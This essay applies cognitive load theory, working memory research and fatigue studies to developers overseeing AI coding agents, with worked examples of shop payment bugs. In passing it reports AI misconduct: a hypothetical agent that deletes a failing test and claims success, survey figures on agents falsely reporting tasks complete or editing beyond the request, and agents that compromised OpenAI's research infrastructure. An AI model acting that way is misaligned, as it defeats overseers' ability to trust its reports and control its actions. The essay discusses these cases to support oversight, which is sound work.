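# Cognitive load theory, fatigue in long AI-assisted debugging sessions, and human oversight of model failures

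## Debugging with AI, working memory and mental fatigue

According to cognitive load theory, learning is limited because people can hold and combine only a few new pieces of information at a time. Educational psychologists developed the theory from the 1980s onwards to improve teaching. Many programmers now spend hours debugging with an AI coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read files, change code and run commands, and some of them end the day exhausted. Cognitive load theory seems to offer an explanation. Perhaps the agent gives them more information than they can keep in mind. This question matters beyond programming, because people also have to notice when AI systems go wrong and work out why.

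A person debugging with AI can struggle for three different reasons. Overload occurs when the task needs more working memory than the person has at that moment, and it can happen in the first five minutes. Mental fatigue develops over a longer period, such as an afternoon, and can make the person tired, careless or reluctant. The person may also not understand the system well enough to oversee it, even when they are rested and the log is short. A clearer display may relieve overload at once, and a night's sleep can reduce fatigue, but neither teaches the person how the system works. Evidence about one of these problems also doesn't transfer easily to another. A ten-minute memory test is weak evidence of how someone will perform in the sixth hour of work, and a developer's report of exhaustion doesn't measure memory.

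### One session, step by step

Suppose an online shop occasionally charges a customer twice. A developer gives an AI agent the complaint and the shop's logs, and the agent reads the payment code and runs it a few times. It suggests that when the payment service answers slowly, the shop resends its request and the service treats the repeat as a new purchase. The agent then edits two files, adds a test, runs all the tests and reports that they pass. The developer has to accept the change, reject it or redirect the agent, perhaps by asking what happens when two of the shop's servers pick up the same order. If redirected, the agent returns with another diagnosis and more edits, and the developer has to decide again.

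Agents debug quickly and largely out of the developer's sight. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) examined how agents locate faults when they can choose their own tools. On programs altered for the test, the agents used an interactive debugger, which pauses a running program so that someone can inspect it, in only 0.2 to 6.2% of attempts. Otherwise they ran the program to see what it did or answered from the source code alone. Encouraging them to use the debugger improved accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, which suggests that they lose little accuracy without it. But working this way also means that the developer often receives the result of a search without having followed it.

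Developers, for their part, seldom set out the whole task at the start. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions, in which developers refined their requests as they went and left part of the comprehension and checking to the agent. They do step in. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The commonest reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. About half also stepped in when the agent changed more than they had asked for. (These are volunteers' accounts of their own habits, which nobody observed.)

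Developers accept AI-suggested changes in different ways. Some of the nine Google developers interviewed for *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) look at a suggested repair and then type a slightly different version by hand. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) skims the new code before releasing it and checks that it matches the agent's running explanation. This check is quick and will catch an edit unrelated to its stated purpose, but it will not catch a wrong diagnosis. For example, if two servers caused the double charges but the agent blamed slow payments, its repair for slow payments would still match its explanation.

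In *Theory of Troubleshooting*, Starr and Storey (2026) treat debugging as the whole activity of removing faults from a program. Troubleshooting is the part in which a person works out why the system behaved unexpectedly, and so builds a mental model, a working understanding of how the system behaves and why. Developers usually alternate between the two, trying a repair when they believe they have understood the problem and returning to troubleshooting if it fails. On this account, troubleshooting begins with puzzlement, so a developer who sees a wrong result and immediately knows the cause has a bug but nothing to troubleshoot. An AI agent can also remove a bug without any person having done any troubleshooting.

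AI-assisted debugging still needs a good deal of human involvement, though less than it did a year ago. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes coding agents as so good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure that one team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with failing experiments. Agents still needed steering on longer work. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, likewise lists parts of AI research that are becoming automated "but humans remain involved", and finds no significant acceleration of the research process from end to end. By late November, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement,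 in which AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next ones, a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two Google statements are in some tension about speed, but both describe people as still involved.

Studies of earlier agents give a rougher idea of how often people reject AI-generated fixes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 46.41% of fixes from four coding agents were rejected. A rejection doesn't always mean the fix was bad, since developers also rejected fixes for problems they considered unimportant. But somebody usually had to look at the fix before rejecting it.

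### Working memory, long-term memory and schemas

Working memory is where a person briefly holds and combines information while thinking. The developer at the online shop uses it to hold the order of two payment requests, the delay between them, the agent's diagnosis and the edit that should fix the problem. Long-term memory holds what a person has already learned.

The classic estimate of short-term memory's capacity comes from the psychologist George Miller. In 1956 he reviewed experiments in which people repeated lists of digits, letters or words immediately after hearing them. They managed about seven items. Miller noted that an item could vary in size, because people can group material into what he called chunks. One practised colleague could repeat forty binary digits by recoding them into a much shorter series of ordinary numbers. In 1959 Lloyd and Margaret Peterson measured how long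 such material lasts. They gave people three consonants to remember, then had them count backwards aloud so that they could not rehearse the letters. After eighteen seconds, people recalled all three only about one time in ten.

In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that Miller's estimate of seven was too high. People who hear a telephone number silently repeat it and break it into groups, so their scores reflect these strategies as well as the capacity of memory itself. Cowan collected experiments that had made rehearsal and grouping difficult, for example by having people repeat an irrelevant word or by showing them the items too briefly. The estimate fell to about four chunks, with most adults between three and five. The two figures differ because Miller's includes the benefit of rehearsal and grouping. Four is probably the better guide to debugging, since a developer who is comparing two explanations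 has little chance to rehearse either. But neither number converts into lines of code or log entries, because what counts as one chunk depends on the reader.

That dependence is central to cognitive load theory. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, stress that working memory limits apply to new information and effectively disappear when a person draws on organised knowledge from long-term memory. This knowledge is held in schemas, which let a person treat many details as one unit. Their main example is Adriaan de Groot's work on chess, which attributed strong players' skill to their memory of board positions and the best move for each.

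A developer who has seen double charges before recognises the pattern: the shop repeats a request, and the payment service cannot tell that it is a repeat. The developer recalls the usual fix along with the cause. A newcomer has to work out the same explanation piece by piece and may forget one piece while looking for the next, so the same log can overload one person and bore another. Cognitive load theory also separates the difficulty of the task itself from the difficulty that poor presentation adds. When an agent wrote the code, an expert's experience with payments still helps, but the expert has no memory of why this particular code looks the way it does.

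### Overload, fatigue, burnout and lapses of attention

Overload depends on what a person is trying to do now, and it can end as soon as a developer weighing three possibilities writes two of them down and considers the third alone. Mental fatigue is tiredness, reluctance to continue or declining performance that builds up over hours of demanding mental work. Repeated overload might well cause fatigue, but that is a hypothesis, and using one word for both would make it true by definition.

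Burnout takes even longer to develop. The World Health Organization describes it as the result of chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed, with exhaustion, growing distance from or cynicism about the job, and a sense of achieving little. Months of bad afternoons with an agent might contribute to burnout, but a single one is not burnout.

Attention can lapse even on an easy task early in the day. For example, a developer whose agent has worked without problems for twenty minutes may approve yet another command without reading it. Wu and colleagues cite earlier findings that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, and that repeated warnings attract less attention over time. In their own survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among those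 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. However, the survey cannot distinguish lapses from deliberate choices, and some of these developers may have decided, reasonably or not, that a command was safe enough to approve without close review.

Mental fatigue is also harder to recognise than it sounds, because feeling tired, performing worse and wanting to stop do not always occur together. Starr and Storey summarise laboratory research in which tired people kept up their results by trying harder, which raised their stress hormones and blood pressure. Their results alone would not have revealed the problem. Starr and Storey also found the reverse problem in interviews with 27 professional developers. One described knowing they were tired but feeling quite certain of what a piece of code said, while skimming past the fault in it.

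The wish to stop can pass. Another developer gave up on a problem on a Friday evening after getting nowhere, had an idea in the shower the next morning, and went back to test it although weekends were normally free. A night's rest may have helped, and having something new to try surely did. The developers were recalling troubleshooting in general, mostly without any AI, and nobody measured their memory or performance at the time. Their accounts are still some evidence of fatigue, because the interviewer asked how troubleshooting felt and deliberately avoided asking about fatigue.

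### Program faults and model failures

The double charge is an ordinary program fault. A developer can in principle reproduce it, trace it to particular lines, change them and check that the fault is gone. A model failure, by contrast, is behaviour by an AI model that departs from what its users or developers intended. Suppose the agent can't stop the double charges, so it deletes the test that detects them and reports the problem as solved. The record of edits will show the deletion, but the shop's code won't show why the agent did it. The cause may be an ambiguous instruction, misleading text the agent read while working, or something the model picked up in training. Milder cases are common. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers often encountered agents that reported a task as complete when parts of it were missing or broken.

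The boundary is less clear in practice because an agent consists of a model and a good deal of ordinary software around it, which has its own bugs. *AgentStepper* (2026) presents a debugger for agents. In its user study, twelve participants followed the record of an agent's steps and looked for the kind of bugs that arise when people build agents. For example, if the surrounding software cuts off test results before the model receives them, the agent may report a success that never happened, and the fix is ordinary programming.

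An overseer is a person responsible for noticing, understanding and correcting failures of an AI system. In a small firm this may be the developer using the agent, and in an AI company it may be a team that watches models during training. When a program has a fault, the overseer can leave much of the work to the agent, but has to make sure that the repair removes the cause and that a test will catch the fault if it returns. A model failure requires more work, because the overseer has to stop the agent, undo or contain what it did, preserve the record, and find out whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. Restoring the deleted test repairs the shop's code but doesn't change the model, so somebody also has to change the agent's instructions, its permissions or the model itself.

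OpenAI dealt with this on a large scale in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that ran its training environments, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, extended its monitoring, and began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A company that doesn't know why its agents misbehaved can still shut down a service, but it will find it much harder to judge when to restart it.

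## How cognitive load theory works

Cognitive load theory began as an argument about problem solving, which includes working out why an agent misbehaved. In 1988 the Australian educational psychologist John Sweller argued that students can solve a mathematics problem correctly and still learn little from it, because the usual way of finding the answer takes up the working memory they need for learning. Teachers commonly explained a new topic, worked through an example or two and then set a long series of problems, so if Sweller was right, conscientious students were spending most of their time on an activity poorly suited to learning.

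### Solving a problem without learning from it

People who have no schema for a problem usually work backwards from the goal, a strategy that psychologists call means-ends analysis. Suppose students have to work out how far a car travels in one minute if it accelerates uniformly from rest to two kilometres a minute. A student who doesn't recognise the problem starts from the distance and recalls that distance is average speed multiplied by time. The problem doesn't give the average speed, so the student has to find that first. It is half the final speed, or one kilometre a minute. The student then returns to the original equation and gets a distance of one kilometre.

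During the search, the student has to keep in mind the facts of the problem, the distance they want, the gap between the two, the equations that might close the gap, and the unfinished step of finding the average speed. In 1998 Sweller and colleagues described this kind of search as an efficient way to solve a problem, but one that has little to do with learning. To do better next time, the student would have to notice what type of problem this is and which steps solve it, and that also takes working memory.

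One way to test the argument is to remove the goal. Instead of asking how far the car has gone, the teacher asks students to calculate as many quantities as they can. They can take whatever step the known figures allow, without keeping in mind the gap between those figures and a goal. Sweller compared the two versions in 1988 using computer models of the solver and a second task that students did at the same time. Students should do worse on the second task when the first takes up more working memory. The load was substantially lower without a specific goal. Worked examples, which show the full solution, also spare students the search. In 1985 Sweller and Graham Cooper found that beginners in algebra learned more from studying worked examples than from solving equivalent problems themselves.

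Unfamiliar rules take up working memory too. Sweller and colleagues cite a 1985 study of puzzles that had the same logical structure but different descriptions, some with familiar rules and others with strange ones. The hardest version was sixteen times as difficult as the easiest. When people memorised the strange rules before starting, the difference shrank considerably, presumably because they no longer had to recall the rules while searching for a solution.

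### Counting interacting elements

In cognitive load theory, an element is anything a person has to learn or has already learned, most often a schema. Elements interact when a person can't make sense of one without considering the others. Element interactivity is the number of elements a given person must process together to understand something.

The load a task places on working memory depends on how many things a person must hold in mind at once, so a short task can place a heavier load than a long one. A chemistry student can learn that Fe stands for iron without thinking about Cu and copper. Learning all the symbols takes a long time, but the student never needs to hold more than one or two in mind. To learn why "all of the words" is correct English and "words the all of" is not, a student has to consider the words together.

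The standard illustration is the school algebra problem of solving a/b = c for a. Cognitive load researchers count the elements for a novice roughly as follows.

| What the novice has to take in | Running count |
|---|---|
| The problem, and the denominator b that stands in the way | 7 |
| Multiplying the left side by b to remove it, which gives ab/b | 10 |
| Multiplying the right side by b as well, to keep the sides equal | 13 |
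| The new equation, ab/b = cb | 20 |
| Cancelling b on the left, which leaves a on its own | 27 |
| Recognising a = cb as the answer | 28 |

Someone who knows algebra has one element to hold in working memory when solving a familiar kind of equation, because they recall the whole procedure as a single schema. That schema can become one element of a harder problem.

Twenty-eight elements are far more than anyone can hold in working memory, yet most people learn algebra. A worked example helps because the student can concentrate on one line and ignore the rest for the moment. A student solving the problem alone can't do this as easily, because they don't know which elements matter until they reach the answer, and some of what they hold in mind will belong to dead ends.

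Some students instead learn a shortcut, that b moves to the other side. Sweller and colleagues point out that this greatly reduces the load but sacrifices understanding. On their account, understanding requires holding all the interacting elements in working memory at once, usually with the help of a schema. A student who uses the shortcut will get this problem right every time, so a correct answer is poor evidence that they understand why the method works.

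### Intrinsic and extraneous load

Intrinsic load is the demand that a task's complexity places on working memory, given what the person already knows. The 28 elements of the algebra problem are intrinsic load for the novice because understanding the procedure requires all of them. A teacher can reduce this load only by setting a simpler task or by helping the student learn more first.

Extraneous load comes from how information is presented or how the work is arranged, so a teacher can reduce it without changing what the student has to learn. Sweller at first used element interactivity to explain only intrinsic load, but by 2010 he had extended it to extraneous load. When a geometry book prints a diagram with the solution underneath, the student reads the name of an angle, searches the diagram for it, and holds it in mind while searching for the next one. Researchers count about eight elements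 in this task, and about two if the book prints each step beside the angle it concerns. The geometry is the same in both layouts, so the six extra elements are extraneous.

Intrinsic and extraneous load add together, so a clumsy layout should do the most harm when the material is already complex. With simple material it may do none, because the student has working memory to spare. Sweller and Paul Chandler tested this prediction in 1994 in four experiments on learning to use computer programs. The layout of the instructions had large effects when the material contained many interacting elements, and no effect when it contained few.

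The best presentation also depends on how much the reader already knows. A worked example spares a novice the search for a solution, but an advanced student doesn't need to search and has to read an explanation of something they already know. In some experiments, advanced students did worse with the extra help. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

### Why germane load stopped being a load

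The 1998 version of the theory had a third component, germane load, which was the effort that went into building schemas. Sweller and colleagues added it to the other two:

total load = intrinsic load + extraneous load + germane load

Good teaching was supposed to reduce extraneous load and increase germane load, while keeping the total within the student's capacity. The idea helped explain why a more demanding lesson sometimes works better. For example, students who practised on varied problems reported a higher load than students who practised on similar ones, but they did better on new problems. Sweller and colleagues concluded that the additional load must have been germane.

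Adding the three loads together caused a problem. Suppose a lesson has an intrinsic load of 4, an extraneous load of 3 and a germane load of 1, for a total of 8. A better diagram cuts the extraneous load to 1, and the student puts the two freed units into learning, which raises the germane load to 3. If germane load simply replaces extraneous load in this way, the total should stay at 8. But numerous studies had found that total load fell when extraneous load fell.

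By 2019, Sweller and colleagues had therefore stopped counting germane load as a separate load. The term now refers to the working memory a person devotes to the task's own complexity, and thus to learning. In the example, the improvement lowers the total from 7 to 5, consistent with the studies, and the student can devote more working memory to the 4 units that matter.

The revision removes the contradiction, but it now explains the earlier benefit of varied practice as a change in intrinsic load. This changes only the label for the load, since the students' scores are the same as before. The result was also less consistent than the original explanation suggested. *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design* (de Jong, 2009) cites an experiment in which people learned to troubleshoot a distillery system. Those who practised on varied faults did better on new ones,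 but they didn't report a higher load while learning.

### Short lessons with known answers

Cognitive load theory predicts how well people learn and perform under different forms of instruction. Most of the evidence comes from short lessons with known correct answers and material that stays the same while the student studies it. Researchers have also generally assumed that a person's working-memory capacity is the same at the end of a lesson as at the beginning.

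The lessons used in experiments can be very short. De Jong's review includes a slideshow of about two and a half minutes, a video of almost four, a text that students read for five and a multimedia lesson of six. Many of the participants were psychology students with no particular interest in the subject, and experimenters rarely let them take notes. De Jong thinks these conditions create a shortage of working memory that ordinary students could avoid. With enough time, they can work through a task one part at a time, and with a notepad they can write down intermediate results instead of remembering them.

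Research on spoken explanations supports this objection. In many experiments, students learned more from a diagram with a spoken explanation than from the same diagram with written text. Cognitive load researchers explain this by saying that working memory handles sights and sounds partly separately, so a student who uses both can hold more at once. But most of those experiments ran the lesson at a fixed, fast pace. Several studies that let students set their own pace found no advantage. Another found an advantage among students who worked through the lesson quickly, but not among those who chose to take longer. Perhaps the students with written text did not have time to both read it and look at the diagram.

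De Jong accepts that the theory applies to tasks such as learning to fly a fighter plane, where people have to decide within seconds and can't replay or write down information. That leaves out much intellectual work, where people can usually pause. However, this objection is about how often overload occurs outside the laboratory, and doesn't show that it never does. Even somebody with a notepad has to hold several facts in mind at once to understand how they fit together.

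Research has also contradicted some of the theory's advice, according to *Revisiting cognitive load theory*. The theory recommends starting with worked examples and gradually moving to independent problem solving, but in studies of what psychologists call productive failure, students who first struggled with a problem learned more from the explanation that followed. The theory also implies that students gain little from practising recall of complex material, but studies of retrieval practice found that recalling material helped people learn it. The article concludes that these contradictions cast doubt on the theory's usefulness in medical education and other complex fields.

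### Can the theory be wrong?

De Jong's most serious criticism is that the theory is "hard or even impossible to falsify". After a demanding lesson, a researcher can conclude that the load was germane if students do well and extraneous if they do badly. In one experiment, students who received ready-made diagrams summarising a text learned more than students who had to draw their own, and the researchers concluded that drawing had imposed extraneous load. But drawing a summary is also an obvious way to build a schema, so the test scores could also mean that drawing was useful work but too demanding for these students.

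The revision of germane load partly addresses this complaint. De Jong had suggested going back to a simpler distinction between processes that contribute to learning and processes that don't, and the theory has moved in that direction. Researchers now have fewer labels, but after seeing the scores they can still attribute a good result to intrinsic load and a bad one to extraneous load.

Cognitive load theory's practical predictions are easier to test than its claim that lessons work by reducing load. An experiment can test whether beginners learn more from worked examples, and the evidence from productive failure suggests that some of the predictions are wrong. But Sweller and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that many of the early experiments didn't measure load directly. Researchers used the theory to design a lesson, and if students learned more from it, they took this as support for the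 theory. Such results are some evidence for it, but students may also have learned more because the lesson was clearer, more interesting or less rushed.

In *How Scientific is Cognitive Load Theory Research?* (2024), Lawson and two colleagues examined studies published in six education journals in 2020 and 2023 and found that most of the research on cognitive load used rigorous designs. The less rigorous studies also did not include recommendations for changing teaching, which Lawson and colleagues contrast with a broader trend in educational psychology. A rigorous design gives reason to believe that a lesson caused an improvement, but it can't establish that working memory was the reason unless the researchers also measured load well.

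Cognitive load is difficult to measure. The most common method is a single question, often given after the lesson, asking people to rate their mental effort on a scale of up to nine points. Some researchers ask about difficulty instead, which can produce different answers. Scores also aren't comparable across studies. De Jong found one study whose most successful group rated its load at around 3 out of 7, and another whose least successful group rated it at 2.5. Nobody knows which score would indicate overload, so when one group reports less load than another, it's possible that both are overloaded or that neither is.

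These ratings are particularly hard to interpret for long tasks. Load can rise and fall within a lesson, and overload depends on the demand at a given moment. A single rating at the end might reflect the peak load, the average, or the total. De Jong cites earlier researchers who admitted they didn't know whether a rating of 5 after five minutes of work meant the same as a 5 after ten. Krieglstein, Beege and colleagues (2025), in *The distorting influence of primacy effects on reporting cognitive load*, called ratings after the lesson risky because it is unclear what people base them on when the material varies in complexity. Primacy effects are a tendency for the beginning of an experience to count too heavily in a judgement of the whole.

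Researchers can instead measure load during the task, for example by asking people to react to a change of colour on the screen while they study. Slower reactions suggest that the lesson is using more working memory. This method doesn't rely on people's recollection, but researchers still can't tell from it whether the load is intrinsic or extraneous.

To separate intrinsic from extraneous load, researchers have asked people one question about the difficulty of the content and another about the difficulty of learning from the materials. De Jong found the results inconsistent and doubted that students could tell the difference. A novice who is lost in a badly written explanation of a hard topic may not know whether the topic or the explanation is causing the difficulty. Germane load has been even harder to measure. *Work-in-Progress* (2026), a conference paper on engineering education, notes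 that the developers of one of the most widely used questionnaires later questioned whether its germane load items were valid.

The newer two-load model is easier to work with, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Rethinking Cognitive Load*, Patterson (2025) tested it with problem-solving lessons that offered different amounts of guidance. Cognitive load and learning did not differ significantly between the groups, but students' prior knowledge strongly predicted their final scores. Patterson interprets the results as supporting the model. They fit the theory's emphasis on prior knowledge, but they don't show that more guidance reduces load.

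Sweller and other supporters of the theory also address the measurement problem by counting the interacting elements before the experiment. The researcher estimates what the students already know, works through the material as they would, and predicts where a change in presentation will matter. The 1994 experiments on computer programs followed this procedure. Because the prediction comes first, students' scores can contradict it, and the researcher doesn't have to ask students how hard they were thinking.

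Counting elements still requires judgement. The researcher has to estimate what each student knows, from a test or a teacher's impression, and can blame a failed prediction on a mistake in that estimate. It's also unclear what counts as one element. In the algebra example, researchers add one for the expression ab/b but seven for the equation ab/b = cb shortly afterwards, apparently one for each symbol. They assign four elements to memorising that the area of a parallelogram is base times height, but only one to memorising a much longer trigonometric formula, reasoning that a student can memorise its parts separately. They find at least sixteen interacting elements in a passage about a rare genetic syndrome, though much of the passage is a list of symptoms that a reader could surely learn one by one, like the chemical symbols.

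Supporters admit that the counts are estimates, but reply that experiments usually compare very different counts, such as 28 elements with one, so miscounting by three or four hardly matters. This is a reasonable defence of those experiments, but it doesn't help much when choosing between two explanations whose counts are close. Most of the counts also come from mathematics and similar subjects, where the researcher has the solution and can list everything a student needs to understand it. When people are looking for an unknown fault, nobody can make a complete list until someone has found the cause.

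## What the theory predicts for a debugging session

The counting is easier with an invented bug, because we know its cause from the start. Suppose an online shop gives returning customers 10% off, and an AI agent has rewritten the checkout to make it faster. The new code stores recent prices temporarily in a cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Soon afterwards, some returning customers start getting the discount twice. One customer with a €100 basket pays €81 instead of €90.

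The bug occurs because the program applies the 10% discount for returning customers before it caches the price. When a returning customer opens the checkout, the program caches the reduced price of €90. A customer who pays immediately pays the right amount. If the customer leaves and comes back, the program loads the cached €90 and takes off another 10%.

### Four elements or six

To understand this bug, a developer has to relate six things: the expected total, the observed total, the discount rule, the flag that marks returning customers, the state of the cache, and the order of function calls. None of them explains the error alone. The discount rule and the flag are both correct. The developer needs to know what is in the cache to see why the bug affects only some customers, and needs to know the order of calls to see why the saved price already includes the discount.

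A developer who had written this code by hand would probably remember the rule, the flag and the order of calls as a single routine that takes off the discount for returning customers and then saves the price. That schema counts as one element, so with the two totals and the state of the cache, the developer would have four elements to hold in mind. The state of the cache stays separate because it depends on what each customer did. Anyone else has to hold all six, and since an agent wrote the code, that may mean everyone at the shop.

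Cowan estimates that people can hold about four new chunks at once, so the theory predicts that the code's author could just about consider the whole bug, but other developers would be overloaded. They could still solve it by studying some elements in isolation before combining them, which is one of the methods Sweller and colleagues list. For example, a developer could read the discount rule, then find out how the cache works, and then consider how the two interact.

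### Repairing generated code

The gap between four elements and six should make generated code harder to repair than code the programmer wrote. Two early studies of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, offer some evidence. In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) asked 24 participants, nearly all of them students, to complete one Python task with Copilot and another with an ordinary tool that completes one word at a time. Five failed to finish within the 20-minute limit with Copilot and two with the ordinary tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

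In three of the five failures, Copilot had produced incorrect code and the participant got stuck trying to debug it. One participant needed to extract the links from a web page, and Copilot suggested a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. Reading the page's structure would have been a better approach, but the participant kept trying to repair the pattern and ran out of time.

Twelve participants tried to repair Copilot's mistakes and found it difficult because they hadn't written the code. One said they had no "initial intuition about where the bugs might be". Seven said they would rather discard the code and write their own. Cognitive load theory can explain this preference, because rewriting the code takes time but leaves the developer with a schema for it.

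For *Grounded Copilot* (2022), Barke, James and Polikarpova watched 20 programmers, most of them academics, use the same assistant for 20 to 40 minutes. One participant could see that a chart was wrong but couldn't find the error in the generated plotting code, and would rather have made the mistake themselves because then they would at least have understood it. Another never finished the task. Copilot had opened a file in read-only mode, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file, and the participant spent a long time adding code for an unrelated operation.

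These accounts fit the prediction, but neither study compared people repairing their own code with people repairing Copilot's. Programmers turned to Copilot for libraries they didn't know well, and the participant with the faulty chart might have struggled with handwritten plotting code too. Neither team measured cognitive load, although Vaithilingam and colleagues blamed "cognitive overload" from constant switching between reading, writing and debugging. Starr and Storey see the same pattern in both studies, an easier start followed by harder troubleshooting. They suggest this shift could increase fatigue if troubleshooting and fatigue are connected. In the first study, 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot, so most evidently thought the easier start was worth the harder troubleshooting.

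In 2022 Copilot suggested code, and the programmer had to run, test and repair it. Later agents plan a change, write it, run it and evaluate the result, and they use far more capable models, so the failure rates from 2022 are out of date. A developer is now less likely to spend 20 minutes debugging a broken search pattern alone. But the developer still hasn't written the code, and may not have followed the debugging either.

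Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed four software engineers using the agent Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four put effort into the planning stage, and most read the agent's plan closely. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did. They had concentrated on the Excel file, and once it looked right they left the code alone.

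Four people doing one task can only illustrate the point. Checking the Excel file took much less working memory than checking the code, so the engineers could avoid overload by not trying to understand the script. The developer at the shop could do the same by confirming that the customer now pays €90 and ignoring the cache. The number of elements therefore predicts load only for someone who is trying to understand the bug.

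### From six elements to nine, and down to seven

Suppose the developer at the shop does want to understand it, and asks the agent for the cause. The agent replies that some customers have two accounts and that the checkout adds their two discounts together. The developer isn't convinced. The agent has also reformatted the delivery form, which has nothing to do with discounts. The developer now has nine elements to deal with: the original six, the agent's diagnosis, the doubt about that diagnosis, and the unrelated edit. *Beyond Productivity* (2026) makes the more general point that load can come from interacting with the AI assistant as well as from the task.

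Two changes would reduce the nine elements to seven. An automated test can compare the expected total with the observed one and report a pass or a failure, which turns two elements into one. Undoing the edit to the delivery form removes another.

However, the pass-or-fail result leaves out figures that can help a developer check the agent's diagnosis. If the checkout had added two 10% discounts together, the customer would have paid €80. The customer actually paid €81, which is what remains after taking 10% off €100 and then 10% off €90. A developer can use this arithmetic to rule out the agent's diagnosis only if the test shows both totals. A good test would report the failure first and make the figures easy to find.

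Whether some of these elements count as intrinsic or extraneous load is open to argument, because it depends on what the developer is trying to do. If the goal is to fix the shop, a wrong diagnosis is a distraction, so it counts as extraneous load. But if the developer has to decide whether to trust the agent with the next bug, they are judging the diagnosis itself, so both it and the doubt are intrinsic. Even the edit to the delivery form becomes relevant, since it shows that the agent changes things nobody asked it to change. A developer judging the agent therefore needs all nine elements, including the three that a developer who only wants a quick fix would be better off without.

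Kalyuga and Singh (2016), in *Rethinking the Boundaries of Cognitive Load Theory in Complex Learning*, point out that the theory traditionally assumes a single goal, acquiring schemas, and sorts load by whether it serves that goal. They propose considering other goals as well, and accept that this would narrow the range of tasks the theory covers. The theory's categories fit debugging only loosely, because a developer under pressure to repair a checkout may not want to learn anything from it.

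Kalyuga and Singh also think different goals could reconcile the evidence for worked examples with the evidence for productive failure. The best time to read an agent's diagnosis may likewise depend on the goal. It makes sense to read it immediately if the shop is losing money, but a developer who will be responsible for the checkout for the next year may do better to look for the cause before reading it.

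If the agent had correctly blamed the cache and the developer had believed it, the diagnosis would have acted like a worked example and spared the developer most of the search. Whether a diagnosis adds to the load or reduces it therefore depends partly on whether it is right, which the developer doesn't yet know.

Counting the doubt as one element is also rather arbitrary. De Jong argues that the number of elements and their interactions don't fully determine difficulty, and gives the example of children who found one version of a puzzle much harder than another although both took the same number of moves. Conflicting information and uncertain relationships can also make material harder. A developer who doubts the diagnosis may have to think through the other elements twice, once assuming the agent is right and once assuming it is wrong, so one extra element seems too few.

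Nine against seven is a small difference when the counts are this rough. The example can suggest which changes should help the developer, but it gives little idea of how much.

### How the tool presents its work

The theory's more specific advice is about how to present information. Four of the effects that researchers have found in lessons have fairly clear counterparts in AI coding tools.

Split attention occurs when people have to combine separate sources of information that make little sense on their own, like the geometry diagram and the solution printed underneath it. Many coding tools show the agent's explanation in a panel beside the code. If the explanation mentions "the second call to the discount function", the developer has to find that call while keeping the rest of the explanation in mind. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats using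 an AI assistant while reading code as doing two tasks at once.

Copilot had a separate pane that showed up to ten alternative suggestions. Five participants in Barke and colleagues' study disliked it and said it added to their load. One had to "draw all these additional connections" to see how a suggestion would fit into the program, and another spent a long time working out how the suggestions differed. But many participants used the pane when they didn't know how to proceed, and some preferred it to suggestions in the code itself. A separate display seems more useful for comparing options than for understanding one edit.

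The obvious remedy is to put each part of the explanation next to the line it concerns, though de Jong observes that a display that combines everything in one place can become unreadable. Developers may also be able to do some of the rearranging themselves, for example by copying the agent's explanation into the code as temporary comments. Sweller and colleagues describe experiments in which students learned to reorganise badly laid-out text and diagrams, and later did better with equally bad materials on another subject than students without that training.

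Attention can also be split over time. An agent may explain its plan, work for ten minutes and then present an edit, by which point the developer has forgotten part of the plan. Showing the relevant part again beside the edit should help. An explanation of how a whole system works, however, contains many interacting elements, so Sweller and colleagues recommend giving it to learners before they start the task and saving simple instructions for the moment they need them. On this advice, the developer should learn how the shop's cache works before debugging begins, and get the command for clearing it when they need to use it.

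Transient information disappears before people have finished using it, so they have to hold it in working memory. Speech and animation are the usual examples in teaching, and the closest equivalent in a coding tool is output that scrolls away while the agent works. If the agent prints the state of the cache and then 200 lines of test results, the developer has to remember the cache state while reading the results. In experiments, learners benefited from controlling the pace of an animation. Breaking an animation into parts with pauses helped novices, but not people who already knew more about the subject.

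Catalan and colleagues saw what looks like this effect. While the agent was writing and running its code, two of the engineers looked away from the screen, and another said, "I'm not reading all of that". The researchers suspect that the text arrived faster than people could process it. But the engineers could scroll back through the conversation, so the information hadn't disappeared. They may have found it too long, or not worth reading as long as the Excel file was correct. A permanent, searchable log would keep the text available but wouldn't give anyone a reason to read it.

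Redundancy is a problem when two sources each make sense alone and contain the same information. In a 1991 experiment, people learned more about blood circulation from a diagram alone than from the same diagram with text describing it, apparently because checking that the two matched took effort. Coding agents often follow an edit with a prose summary. A developer who can read the edit easily may gain nothing from also reading that the discount function now runs after the price is saved.

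However, the summary is redundant only if it is accurate, and a developer overseeing the agent can't assume that. If the summary says that the agent changed only the discount function, comparing it with the edit will reveal that the agent also changed the delivery form. De Jong makes a similar point about teaching, where working out how a graph and a formula correspond can be a good way to understand both, even though they may contain the same information. De Jong also cites research in which repeated information helped learners when it was short and close to what it described. A one-line summary above each edit is probably better than a page of prose or no summary.

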